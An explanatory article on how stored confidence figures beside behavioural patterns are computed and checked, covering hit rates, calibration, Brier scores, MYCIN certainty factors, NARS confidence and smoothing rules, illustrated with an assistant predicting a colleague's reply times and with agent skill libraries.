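# Stored Accuracy Claims: How Systems Record Confidence in Behavioural Patterns, and Whether the Figures Hold Up

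## What a stored accuracy claim is

A stored accuracy claim is a number that a person or a program keeps beside a generalisation about behaviour to record how reliable it is. People do this loosely ("nine times out of ten he's late"). Assistants built on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, write short notes about the people they deal with and attach a score to each note. Experimental scheduling programs computed similar scores in the early 1990s. A program may act on a high-scoring note without asking anyone, and delete a low-scoring one. Most of the vocabulary for judging such numbers comes from weather forecasting and data mining, where the same problem came up earlier.

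Suppose a software assistant handles messages for a small office. It has stored a note about one of the people it writes to: "when Ana gets a message before noon, she answers within the hour". The note has the figure 80% beside it.

### The parts of the record

The note has a condition (a message reaches Ana before noon) and a prediction (she answers within the hour). Together they make a *pattern*, a generalisation of the form "in condition C, expect behaviour B", kept for repeated use. An entry recording that Ana replied quickly last Tuesday is not a pattern, because it contains no prediction. The 80% is the *stated figure*, the number stored with a pattern as its accuracy or confidence, whatever its origin. The figure alone doesn't show whether the assistant counted answers or guessed.

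The note lacks a date and the evidence behind its figure. Sixteen quick answers to twenty messages and four quick answers to five messages both make 80%, but the first count has a greater weight of evidence. Without a date, nobody can tell whether the figure describes Ana's present job or one she left in the spring. The wording also leaves unclear whether an automatic out-of-office reply counts as an answer, and which time zone applies to "noon" when Ana travels. Two people could therefore check the note against the same inbox and get different percentages.

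Some systems store more than a bare figure such as "80%", so a later reader has more to go back to. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches a person's screen and writes sentences about that person. Each sentence carries a confidence between 0 and 1, a factor for how fast it goes stale, links to the observations that support it, and a written explanation. "Author is a Ph.D. student" gets a factor of 1.0, the slowest decay, while a note about debugging a memory leak gets 0.6. The memory system in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) stores an accumulated weight next to the confidence. In one example, it merges several remarks about the taste of coffee into a single entry with a positive confidence of 0.86 and a weight of 22.4.

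### What the 80% claims

Anyone who relies on the note accepts three claims. The first is that Ana usually answers morning messages within the hour. The second is that she does so 80% of the time, rather than 65% or 95%. The third is that the assistant is justified in putting the figure at 80%, which is a claim about the assistant's knowledge rather than about Ana.

Whether a figure is correct is a separate question from whether the assistant had good grounds for it. Suppose Ana has answered morning messages promptly for years, but the assistant had seen only two of them when it wrote the note, and it put "80%" because its instructions called for a number. The pattern exists, but the assistant didn't have enough evidence to state 80%, even if the figure happens to be correct. Now suppose the assistant carefully counts a hundred mornings and finds eighty prompt answers, while Ana's long-run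 rate is 76%. The assistant has good grounds for saying 80%, although the figure is slightly too high.

The difference matters because the assistant produces all its figures in much the same way. If its 80% for Ana is correct only by luck, that is no reason to trust the 80% it has stored for someone else.

### Checking the figure against Ana's answers

To illustrate the standard terms, suppose the assistant found the pattern in March from twenty morning messages, sixteen of which Ana answered within the hour. She receives 200 more messages from April to June.

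| Message arrives | Messages | Answered within the hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before noon | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| After noon | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| Any time | 200 | 156 | 78% |

The results from the 200 later messages are *held-out outcomes*, meaning that the assistant did not use them to find the pattern or to set its figure. The March results are not held-out, because the assistant found the pattern in them. If Ana had answered only 65 of the 100 later morning messages in time, the 80% figure would still be correct for March, but it would have been a poor forecast of the later messages.

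Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested stored patterns this way in *PEAM*. PEAM is a phone program that learns rules about when its owner switches between Wi-Fi and mobile data. The researchers took about two months of records from each of 82 people, generated rules from the earlier part and checked them on the later part. When a rule applied, it matched the owner's actual choice 72.34% of the time, compared with 99.13% for simulated users.

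Those percentages are hit rates, pooled over many rules. A pattern's *hit rate* is the share of cases meeting its condition in which its prediction comes true. For Ana it is 80 out of 100, not counting her afternoon messages. The *base rate* is how often the predicted behaviour occurs across all cases, whether or not they meet the condition. Here it is 156 out of 200, or 78%.

The note adds little to Ana's overall record. Someone who knew only that she tends to be quick would expect an answer within the hour 78% of the time, and the condition "before noon" adds two percentage points. *Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997) gives a well-known example of this problem in data mining. In its invented grocery shop, 25% of customers buy tea and 20% buy both tea and coffee, so the rule "people who buy tea also buy coffee" holds 80% of the time. (Data miners call this share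 the rule's "confidence", though it is a conditional frequency and doesn't measure anyone's belief.) But 90% of all customers buy coffee, so tea buyers are less likely than other customers to buy it, and a shopkeeper who saw only the 80% would conclude the opposite.

Brin and colleagues divide the share of customers who buy both tea and coffee by the share expected if the purchases were unrelated: 0.20 / (0.25 × 0.90) = 0.89. A value below 1 means that customers who buy one are less likely than average to buy the other. The same ratio for Ana's mornings is 0.80 / 0.78, or about 1.03. They also recommend a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance alone would produce. If the time of day made no difference, Ana would answer about 78 messages before noon and 78 after. She answered 80 and 76, which gives a chi-squared value of roughly 0.47, far below the 3.84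 needed for significance at the usual 95% level. So the note is true, but these messages give no reason to think that the time of day is related to whether Ana answers.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the agreement between a whole set of stated figures and observed frequencies, whereas a hit rate belongs to one pattern. If the figures are well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions given 80% come true. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard definition in the same form, for the long run of events to which a forecaster assigns 30%. Suppose the assistant's several notes about Ana yield fifty predictions at 80% and forty at 60% over the summer. If forty of the first group and twenty-four of the second come true, the figures are well calibrated. If only thirty-one of the fifty come true, the assistant's 80% predictions have been right 62%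 of the time. One slow reply doesn't show whether the 80% figure is accurate, because an 80% pattern should fail one time in five.

Real forecasters can miss by more than that. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated chance was 80% or higher, it rained about half the time. The forecasts were still somewhat useful, since it rained only 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%.

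Forecasts can be well calibrated and still useless. An assistant that stored 78% for every message to Ana, morning or afternoon, would match her record from April to June exactly but would never help anyone decide when to write to her. It has no *resolution*, which is how far the observed frequencies differ between predictions given different figures, because it gives every prediction the same figure. Splitting the day at noon produces a difference of four points. Suppose another assistant consults Ana's calendar instead, and has stored 90% for times when she is free and 50% for times when she is in a meeting. Of the same 200 messages, 140 arrive while she is free, and she answers 126 of them within the hour; 60 arrive during meetings, and she answers 30 within the hour. The total is still 156, but the two frequencies are now forty points apart.

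The *Brier score* is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

N is the number of predictions, p is the probability stated for each one, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. With a stated 80%, each quick answer from Ana adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum and each slow one adds 0.8² = 0.64. Averaged over her hundred mornings, the score is 0.16. A stated 95% would have scored 0.1825, which is worse because 95% is overconfident.

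For all 200 messages, three ways of forecasting Ana compare as follows. Each is perfectly calibrated.

| What the assistant stores | Stated figures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One figure for every message | 78% | 0.1716 |
| Morning and afternoon | 80% and 76% | 0.1712 |
| Free and in a meeting | 90% and 50% | 0.1380 |

The noon pattern improves the score by 0.0004. Because all three sets of figures match the frequencies, all of the calendar's advantage comes from resolution. Statisticians can split any Brier score into such components, and they draw reliability diagrams to show calibration alone. The comparison has to use the same messages throughout, because some are easier to predict than others. For a colleague who answers 99% of messages within the hour, a single stored figure of 99% scores about 0.01 without any skill.

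Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. Squaring the error achieves this. If the true chance of a quick answer is q and the assistant states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. An assistant that predicted a quick answer to all 200 messages with complete certainty would score 0.22, worse than the one that stored the base rate. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the values given here. On that scale, ten sample forecasts in the article score 0.19, compared with 0.42 for forecasting the actual frequency of rain, 30%, every time.

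### Why anyone stores the number

When a program stores many patterns, some of them will conflict. Suppose a message goes to Ana at ten in the morning, while she is in a meeting, and the assistant also has a note, marked 50%, that she does not answer within the hour during meetings. In PEAM, the rule with the most matching conditions wins, and the confidence score only breaks ties. Here each note has one matching condition, so the assistant would follow the note with the higher figure and expect a prompt reply. This is questionable even if both figures are accurate, because neither is specific to morning messages that arrive during meetings.

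Stored figures also help a program decide whether to act or to ask. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out the reasoning for LookOut, a program that offered to make calendar entries from e-mails. The designer gives each combination of action and outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the program picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a client needs Ana's approval. The assistant can promise it within the hour, ask its user whether to promise, or promise nothing, and the values (again invented) are these:

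| | Ana answers in time | Ana does not |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask the user | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Promise nothing | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The expected values cross at two thresholds. Below about 33% the assistant should promise nothing, above about 86% it should promise, and in between it should ask, so at 80% it asks. If it had stored 90% for Ana when the true figure was still 80%, it would have made the promise and broken it one time in five, for an average value of 0.80 instead of the 0.84 from asking. The thresholds depend on the stakes. If a broken promise were less embarrassing, worth 0.3 instead of 0, the upper threshold would drop to 75% and the original 80% would be enough to justify promising.

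Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, let users set one confidence threshold for seeing the program's suggestions and a second, probably higher, for letting it act alone. They also planned to give users graphs of the program's past predictions, right and wrong, plotted against its confidence in each.

The last use is removing bad rules. PEAM's language model gives each new rule a starting score. The program then raises the score by a fixed step whenever the owner's choice agrees with the rule, and lowers it by a fixed step when the owner chooses otherwise or ignores a suggestion. If the score falls far enough, the program permanently removes the rule. This can work, but it does not make the score a percentage. If the steps up and down were equal, a rule that was right 60% of the time would gain more often than it lost, and its score would tend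 to keep climbing well past 0.6. Wan and colleagues report how accurate the rules were overall, but not how each rule's score compared with how often that rule was right.

A reader who finds "80%" beside Ana's name therefore needs to know what the number means, whether it came from a count of her replies, a formula or a language model's guess, and whether outcomes support it. *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* (2026), for instance, calculates confidence in a fact about users from the strength of a statistical signal, the sample size and the size of the effect, using coefficients that have yet to be calibrated. A 0.8 from that formula could be mistaken for a hit rate, but it isn't one. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a system that treats a model's reported confidence as one clue among several, not as a probability. The system estimates from recorded cases how likely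 a stored belief is to be wrong, and uses held-out cases to choose how to calibrate that estimate before the agent acts on the belief.

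## What the number can mean

A stored 0.8 can have at least four meanings, and designers have used words such as "confidence" and "certainty" for several of them. Beside the note about Ana's morning messages, it could mean any of these:

| Reading | What 0.8 would mean for Ana |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | She answers 80 of every 100 morning messages within the hour |
| Change in belief | Arrival before noon makes a quick answer much likelier than it was, wherever the chance started |
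| Amount of evidence | The assistant has seen four morning messages (on one common scale) |
| Confidence in one prediction | There is an 80% chance that she answers this particular message within the hour |

A program can compute any of these correctly and still mislead a reader who takes the number for one of the others.

### Hit rates in association rules

Data miners count hit rates over large databases. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, looked for rules in supermarket sales records, such as "90% of transactions that include bread and butter also include milk". Two figures describe each rule. If X is the set of items in the condition, Y the predicted item and N the number of transactions, then

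$$\text{support} = \frac{n(X \text{ and } Y)}{N} \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{n(X \text{ and } Y)}{n(X)}$$

Confidence is the rule's hit rate, which is 90% in this example. Support is the share of all transactions that contain bread, butter and milk. For Ana's 200 messages from April to June, the rule "if before noon, then within the hour" has a support of 40% (80 of 200) and a confidence of 80%.

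Agrawal and colleagues warn against confusing confidence with support. They treat confidence as the strength of a rule and link support to statistical significance. They also give a commercial reason for requiring a minimum support: a shop has little to gain from a rule that covers hardly any sales. But support is a share of the database, so readers need to know the database's size to tell how much evidence there is. A support of 40% means 80 cases in a database of 200 messages, but only two in a database of five.

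Neither support nor confidence includes the base rate, which is why the tea and coffee rule from Brin and colleagues was misleading. A useless rule and a useful one can therefore have identical figures. Suppose bread and butter appear together in 200 of a shop's 1,000 transactions, and 180 of those 200 also include milk. The rule that bread and butter predict milk then has a support of 18% and a confidence of 90%. If 900 of the 1,000 transactions include milk, the rule doesn't help predict it. If only 300 do, milk is three times as likely in transactions with bread and butter (90%) as in transactions overall (30%).

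### Changes in belief: MYCIN's certainty factors

The expert system MYCIN applied rules taken from human specialists to diagnose and treat meningitis and blood infections. Shortliffe and Buchanan developed its method for handling uncertainty in the mid-1970s, and many other rule-based systems adopted it. As Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an expert attached a number between −1 and 1 to each rule of the form "if e then h". This *certainty factor* (CF) records how much the evidence e should change someone's belief in the hypothesis h. A positive factor raises the belief, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. How probable h is afterwards depends on both the factor and how probable h was before.

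The original definition measured a rise in belief as a share of the distance left to certainty, and a fall as a share of the distance to zero:

$$CF = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(h|e) - p(h)}{1 - p(h)} & \text{if } e \text{ raises the probability of } h \\[2ex] \dfrac{p(h|e) - p(h)}{p(h)} & \text{if } e \text{ lowers it} \end{cases}$$

MYCIN used certainty factors to rank hypotheses, and Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), showed how the ranking can be wrong. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the program ranks the less probable hypothesis first.

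Experts may also have had different things in mind when they supplied the numbers. According to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986), the people who built early versions of MYCIN's rules asked experts vague questions such as "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" and "How strongly does E confirm H?" An expert would tend to answer the first with a final degree of belief and the second with a change in belief. A doctor who already thought an infection likely could reasonably give a high number for the first and a low number for the second. MYCIN's developers had begun with probability theory and, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, gradually came to reject a purely probabilistic reading of the weights.

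To combine rules, MYCIN used simple formulas, which Heckerman illustrates with a burglar alarm. Dr Watson, a neighbour with a taste for practical jokes, telephones Mr Holmes to say that the alarm at Holmes's house is sounding. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, reports it too. Holmes has three rules:

- if Watson calls, then the alarm is sounding (0.5);
- if Gibbons calls, then the alarm is sounding (0.9);
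- if the alarm is sounding, then there is a burglary (0.99).

The two calls bear on the same hypothesis, so their factors go into the *parallel-combination* formula:

$$CF_{12} = \begin{cases} CF_1 + CF_2 - CF_1CF_2 & \text{both positive} \\ CF_1 + CF_2 + CF_1CF_2 & \text{both negative} \\ \dfrac{CF_1 + CF_2}{1 - \min(|CF_1|, |CF_2|)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95 for the alarm. *Serial combination* then multiplies this by the factor linking alarm to burglary, which gives 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 for burglary. If the evidence counts against the intermediate step, here the alarm, the result is zero.

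The original definition doesn't fit these formulas, because it makes the result depend on the order of the evidence. In Heckerman's example, belief in a hypothesis starts at 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, belief rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

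A different definition removes the problem. The *likelihood ratio* λ compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. It is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on the hypothesis. Heckerman showed that the parallel formula follows exactly from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, if

$$\lambda = \frac{p(e|h)}{p(e|\text{not } h)} \qquad CF = \begin{cases} (\lambda - 1)/\lambda & \lambda \geq 1 \\ \lambda - 1 & \lambda < 1 \end{cases}$$

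Watson's 0.5 then corresponds to a ratio of 2 and Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so together they raise the odds of an alarm by a factor of 20, and the combined figure is (20 − 1)/20 = 0.95. In the example with the two orders, the belief ends at about 0.53 either way.

Heckerman also supplies ordinary probabilities for the story, including a prior chance of burglary of 1 in 10,000. With those probabilities, the two calls multiply the odds of a burglary by about 16, which matches the factor of 0.94 but raises the chance of a burglary to only about 0.16%. Holmes would be badly wrong to read 0.94 as a 94% chance of burglary, even though the figure was calculated correctly.

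The same confusion could arise over Ana and her colleagues. A certainty factor of 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5. Evidence of that strength raises the chance of a reply within the hour to 36% for a colleague who answers 10% of messages that quickly, and to 83% for one who answers half of them that quickly. Hit rates can also be converted to certainty factors, given a base rate. Ana's 80% hit rate for mornings, against a base rate of 78%, gives a certainty factor of only 0.11. The tea and coffee rule, at 80% against a base rate of 90%, gives −0.56.

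Two programs that both store changes in belief may still use different scales. Heckerman proved that infinitely many definitions satisfy the requirements for parallel combination. One of them is (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), where 0.8 means a ratio of 9 instead of 5.

### Why a rule's number does not hold in every context

MYCIN's formulas treat an uncertain rule like a logical one. The logical rule that parallel lines do not meet holds however anyone found out that the lines are parallel (the *principle of detachment*) and whatever else is true (the *principle of locality*). Heckerman shows that uncertain rules often violate both principles.

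Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, turns on the radio and hears that there has been one. The alarm is now more likely to be sounding, but a burglary is less likely, because the earthquake would account for the noise. The formulas pass the increased belief in the alarm straight on to the burglary. The probabilities here follow from Heckerman's figures for the story:

| | After the two calls | After the calls and the news |
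|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alarm is sounding | 17% | 73% |
| Probability of a burglary | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| Certainty factor for a burglary, from the formulas | 0.94 | 0.99 |

This is a failure of detachment, since what follows from the alarm depends on why Holmes believes in it. Trying to correct it by adding the rule "if there is an earthquake, then there is a burglary", with a factor of −0.7, would cause a failure of locality. If nobody had telephoned, news of an earthquake should leave Holmes's belief in a burglary unchanged, but the new rule would lower it. Holmes would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and news to get every case right with such rules.

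Correlated reports cause a different error. In an example Heckerman takes from Henrion, television, radio and newspapers all report that the Chernobyl disaster has killed thousands of people. Three independent reports would be strong evidence, but if all three come from one telephone interview, they are little stronger than that interview alone. If each report has a factor of 0.6, the parallel formula gives 0.94 for the three together. This multiplies the odds by almost 16, whereas a single report multiplies them by 2.5. The formula is exact only when the pieces of evidence are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. An assistant could make the same error by storing three notes about Ana ("quick before noon", "quick on weekdays", "quick when the question is short"), all learned from the same twenty messages, and counting them as three reasons to expect a prompt reply.

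The general argument has four steps:

1. A logical rule has no exceptions, so nothing else that someone learns can weaken it.
2. An uncertain rule has exceptions that its wording leaves out, and its number summarises how common they are. An alarm usually indicates a burglary, on this view, except when something else has set it off.
3. Other facts can make the exceptions more or less common, and so can the way in which someone came to believe that the rule's condition holds.
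4. The number is therefore right only for the mixture of circumstances in which someone counted or judged it. Anyone who knows more about the present circumstances may need a different number.

MYCIN nevertheless performed well. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and doubted that the method would do as well in many other fields. Heckerman instead recommends belief networks, which are diagrams of which events directly influence which others, with probabilities attached. In a belief network, the earthquake lowers the chance of a burglary only when there is an alarm to explain.

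### Amount of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how strongly the evidence favours a conclusion from how much evidence there is. He called the amount of evidence the *weight* of an argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes imagined one urn with equal numbers of black and white balls, and another where the proportions are unknown but any ball drawn is as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first.

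In Keynes's view, greater weight doesn't make a conclusion "more likely to be right". One half is the correct probability for either urn on the evidence available, and further evidence that changes the figure doesn't show that the earlier judgment was mistaken. Keynes also thought that people could compare weights only in some cases, mainly when one body of evidence includes another and adds to it. According to Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, philosophers still have no standard way to measure weight.

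The phrase "weight of evidence" has a second meaning, which can cause confusion here. Heckerman notes that Peirce in 1878, and later Good, used it for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures a change in belief. If ten observations favour a hypothesis and ten equally strong ones count against it, their total weight is zero in Peirce's sense, but in Keynes's sense the twenty together weigh more than any one of them.

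For evidence that a program can count, there is a simple measure. Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to reason with incomplete knowledge while new evidence keeps arriving. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, gives each statement two numbers:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{w^+}{w} \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

Here w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part of it that supports the statement, and k is a constant, normally 1. Confidence is the evidence the system has now, divided by what it will have once k more units arrive. It starts at 0 and approaches 1, but no amount of observation takes it all the way. With k = 1, two records for Ana compare like this:

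| Quick answers | Frequency | Confidence | Frequency after one more slow answer | Frequency after one more quick answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 400 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.800 |

A high confidence means that the next case will not change the frequency much. The course notes in Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* point out that it doesn't mean the frequency is closer to a true probability. A high confidence also doesn't mean that the prediction usually comes true. If Ana has received four morning messages and answered every one of them late, the statement that she answers within the hour has a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. A reader who mistook the 0.8 for a hit rate would wrongly expect her to answer most morning messages within the hour.

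### Confidence in one particular prediction

When Ana gets a message at ten on a Tuesday morning, the assistant needs a probability for that particular message. The 80% for mornings can be a correct hit rate but a poor guide to this reply if the assistant has information beyond the pattern's condition, such as a meeting in her calendar.

Adding a condition can raise or lower a figure. In another invented shop from Brin and colleagues, 52% of coffee buyers also buy doughnuts, but only 44% of those who buy both coffee and tea do. A program with a cutoff of 50% would keep the rule about coffee and reject the one about coffee and tea. It would then predict doughnuts for customers who buy both drinks, although most of them don't buy doughnuts.

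Sometimes the assistant knows nothing about a message beyond the pattern's condition. Even then, a hit rate from a few cases may not be the best figure for the next one. Wang combines frequency and confidence into an "expectation", the rate at which the system should bet on the next case:

$$e = c\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{w^+ + k/2}{w + k}$$

The expectation is 0.75 for four quick answers out of five and 0.799 for 400 out of 500. The less evidence there is, the closer the figure stays to one half. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" because it sets how cautious the system is, and gives no single best value. With k = 10, the expectation for four out of five falls to 0.6, and the one for 400 out of 500 only to 0.794.

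"Expectation" also has more than one definition. *PLN and NARS* (2024), a comparison of NARS with another reasoning system, defines it as frequency times confidence, which gives 0.67 for four out of five. With less evidence, this result moves towards 0, an expectation of failure, while the result of Wang's formula moves towards 0.5, an even bet.

### One number or two

For a single decision, one probability is enough. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), compares an ordinary coin with one that a crooked gambler has made in a basement. People feel surer of the 50% for the ordinary coin. But someone betting on the next toss, with no idea which way the gambler's coin might lean, should bet the same way on either coin. Keynes had similar doubts about the use of weight. He found it plausible that weight should affect what people do, but hard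 to think of a clear example.

Pearl accepts that the two coins differ and argues that an ordinary probability model already represents the difference. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The overall chance of heads is 50%. The model also shows how far that figure would move if someone found out which kind of coin it was, and people are sure of a probability when the spread of possible answers is narrow. For the ordinary coin, the chance of tampering is negligible, so there is almost no spread. On this account, a program can calculate its confidence in a figure when it needs to, without storing a second number.

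Pearl uses a medical example from Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives at a clinic where 10% of the people referred have stomach cancer. After a long series of questions, the doctor may still put the chance at 10%, but will be more willing to act on it because the answers have ruled out other explanations that could have changed the figure. Pearl argues that the doctor's confidence depends on those other explanations, not on whether more answers are coming. If a patient refuses to answer anything, further questioning won't change the 10%, but that doesn't make the doctor any surer of it.

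The argument for storing two numbers is that one is not enough to update a record when new evidence arrives. If Ana answers the next three morning messages late, a record of four out of five becomes four out of eight, or 50%, while a record of 400 out of 500 becomes 400 out of 503, still about 80%. A program that has stored only "0.8" has no way to calculate the new figure. Merging two sources raises the same problem. In an example from Wang's *Formalization of Evidence* (2011), one source has seen ten crows, nine of them black, and another has seen four different crows, three of them black. Together they make twelve out of fourteen, or 86%, which cannot be calculated from 90% and 75% alone because it depends on how many crows each source saw. Wang concludes that a system open to new evidence should attach at least two numbers to every belief.

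The amount of evidence also matters when a program can look for more before acting. Keynes conceded that when knowledge is slight and easy to increase, it is often best to learn more first, though he could find no principle for deciding when to stop.

Pearl's argument works for a program that models why Ana answers quickly or slowly, including her meetings, holidays and workload. A list of notes has no such model. Once the assistant has written "80%" and discarded the messages, nothing in the note shows how easily the figure should change, so the assistant has to store that information separately. The simplest way is to keep the two counts. "16 of 20" gives the frequency of 0.8 and, with k = 1, Wang's confidence of 0.95, and anyone who prefers a different formula, or a range instead of a single figure, can calculate it from the same counts. Whether a confidence figure needs a third number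 to show how reliable it is remains a separate dispute, but with the counts, the only thing to check is whether someone counted correctly.

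## Figures computed from recorded outcomes

A program that records a pattern's successes and trials can compute a figure by dividing the first by the second, or it can adjust that ratio to allow for a short record. The choice matters most in the first few cases, when many programs decide whether to use a pattern or drop it. Other update rules also raise the figure after every success and lower it after every failure, but they don't estimate the hit rate.

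### From a count to a figure

Suppose Ana has answered s of n morning messages within the hour. The *raw frequency*, s/n, is 0.80 for both 4 out of 5 and 400 out of 500. It tends toward extreme values when n is small. After one message it must be 0 or 1, and before the first it is undefined.

*Laplace smoothing* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

$$\frac{s + 1}{n + 2}$$

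Wang's expectation, with k set to 2, gives 0.71 for 4 out of 5 and 0.799 for 400 out of 500. A single quick answer (1 out of 1) gives 0.67 instead of 1, and an empty record gives 0.5. The formula is a simple case of *shrinkage*, which pulls a figure based on few cases towards a prior value, in this case one half.

One half is an odd starting point for someone who usually answers quickly. The *Beta posterior* lets a program choose another. A Beta distribution is a curve showing how plausible each possible hit rate is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape and work like imaginary successes and failures. If a program starts with α₀ and β₀ and then sees s successes in n cases, the new curve has the mean

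$$\frac{\alpha_0 + s}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + n}$$

With α₀ = β₀ = 1, every hit rate is equally plausible at the start, and the mean equals Laplace's figure. Suppose instead that Ana answers 78% of all messages within the hour and the assistant gives this rate the weight of ten messages, so α₀ = 7.8 and β₀ = 2.2. Four quick answers out of five then give 0.79. If her first two morning replies are both late, the figure falls to 0.65, whereas Laplace smoothing would give 0.25 and the raw frequency 0. The weight of ten messages is a judgment, and with so short a record it affects the figure more than Ana's replies do.

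The *Wilson interval*, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a range and needs no prior. It contains every hit rate that lies close enough to the observed share, where "close enough" means within z standard errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ for the raw frequency, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

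A cruder method takes 0.80 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 4 out of 5, this gives a range of 0.45 to 1.15, which includes impossible rates above 1.

| Rule | 4 of 5 | 400 of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Laplace smoothing | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Beta posterior from α₀ = β₀ = 1, middle 95% | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Wilson interval, 95% | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

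For the assistant's March record of 16 out of 20, Laplace smoothing gives 0.77 and the Wilson interval runs from 0.58 to 0.92. That range includes Ana's overall rate of 78%, so the March record alone could not have shown that mornings differed from her overall rate.

The lower end of an interval is a cautious figure, so an assistant that stored 0.38 for every pattern with a record of 4 out of 5 would usually understate how often those patterns come true. Both intervals assume that each message has the same chance of a quick answer, independently of the others, but five messages from one quiet morning provide less evidence than five from different weeks. Neither interval allows for the possibility that the assistant picked this pattern out of many because its early record looked good.

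### Success counts in skill libraries

Many language-model agents keep a library of *skills*, which are stored procedures or code for recurring tasks. A skill's success rate is the hit rate of the pattern "when the agent uses this skill, the task succeeds".

*From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MSCE, a system that applies Laplace's formula to each skill's record. A new skill starts on probation with a figure of 0.5. It becomes active when the figure exceeds 0.6, and the system archives it if repeated failures take the figure below 0.2. A skill can become active after a single use. If that use succeeds, smoothing lowers the figure from 1 to 0.67, which is still above the activation threshold. A skill that works only 20% of the time therefore has a one in five chance of becoming active on its first use. The Wilson interval for one success out of one runs from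 0.21 to 1.

Explicit approval or rejection by the user also changes the figure, with a step size of 0.1, so the counts alone no longer determine it. Tang and colleagues call the reliability scores heuristic signals, useful for ranking and revising skills. The feedback can also involve judgment, because when a task has no numerical reward, a language model turns the user's comments into one. That reward gives 45% of the weight to whether the agent achieved the goal, 30% to how well it worked and 25% to the user's satisfaction.

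RATs, a robot system described in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), requires more evidence. In the paper's experiments, robots invent practice tasks, attempt them and save code that worked as skills in a library. The library records how often the robot has used each skill and how often it succeeded. A new skill starts as "experimental". It becomes "verified" after at least three uses with a success rate of 50% or more, and "deprecated" after at least ten uses with a rate of 20% or less. The planner receives verified skills before experimental ones and normally doesn't receive deprecated ones.

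Three uses are still very few. A skill that works one time in four has a 16% chance of succeeding at least twice in its first three uses. In one snapshot of the library, all three verified skills had success rates below the 50% needed for promotion:

| Skill | Uses | Success rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a grasp from above | 16 | 25% | Verified |
| Grasp from above and lift | 12 | 42% | Verified |
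| Work out which way to pull | 7 | 43% | Verified |
| Push a surface inward | 2 | 100% | Experimental |

RATs can demote a verified skill after sustained poor performance, but none of these records had triggered a demotion. The "verified" label therefore shows that a skill once met the standard, and a reader needs the counts to know how it has performed since.

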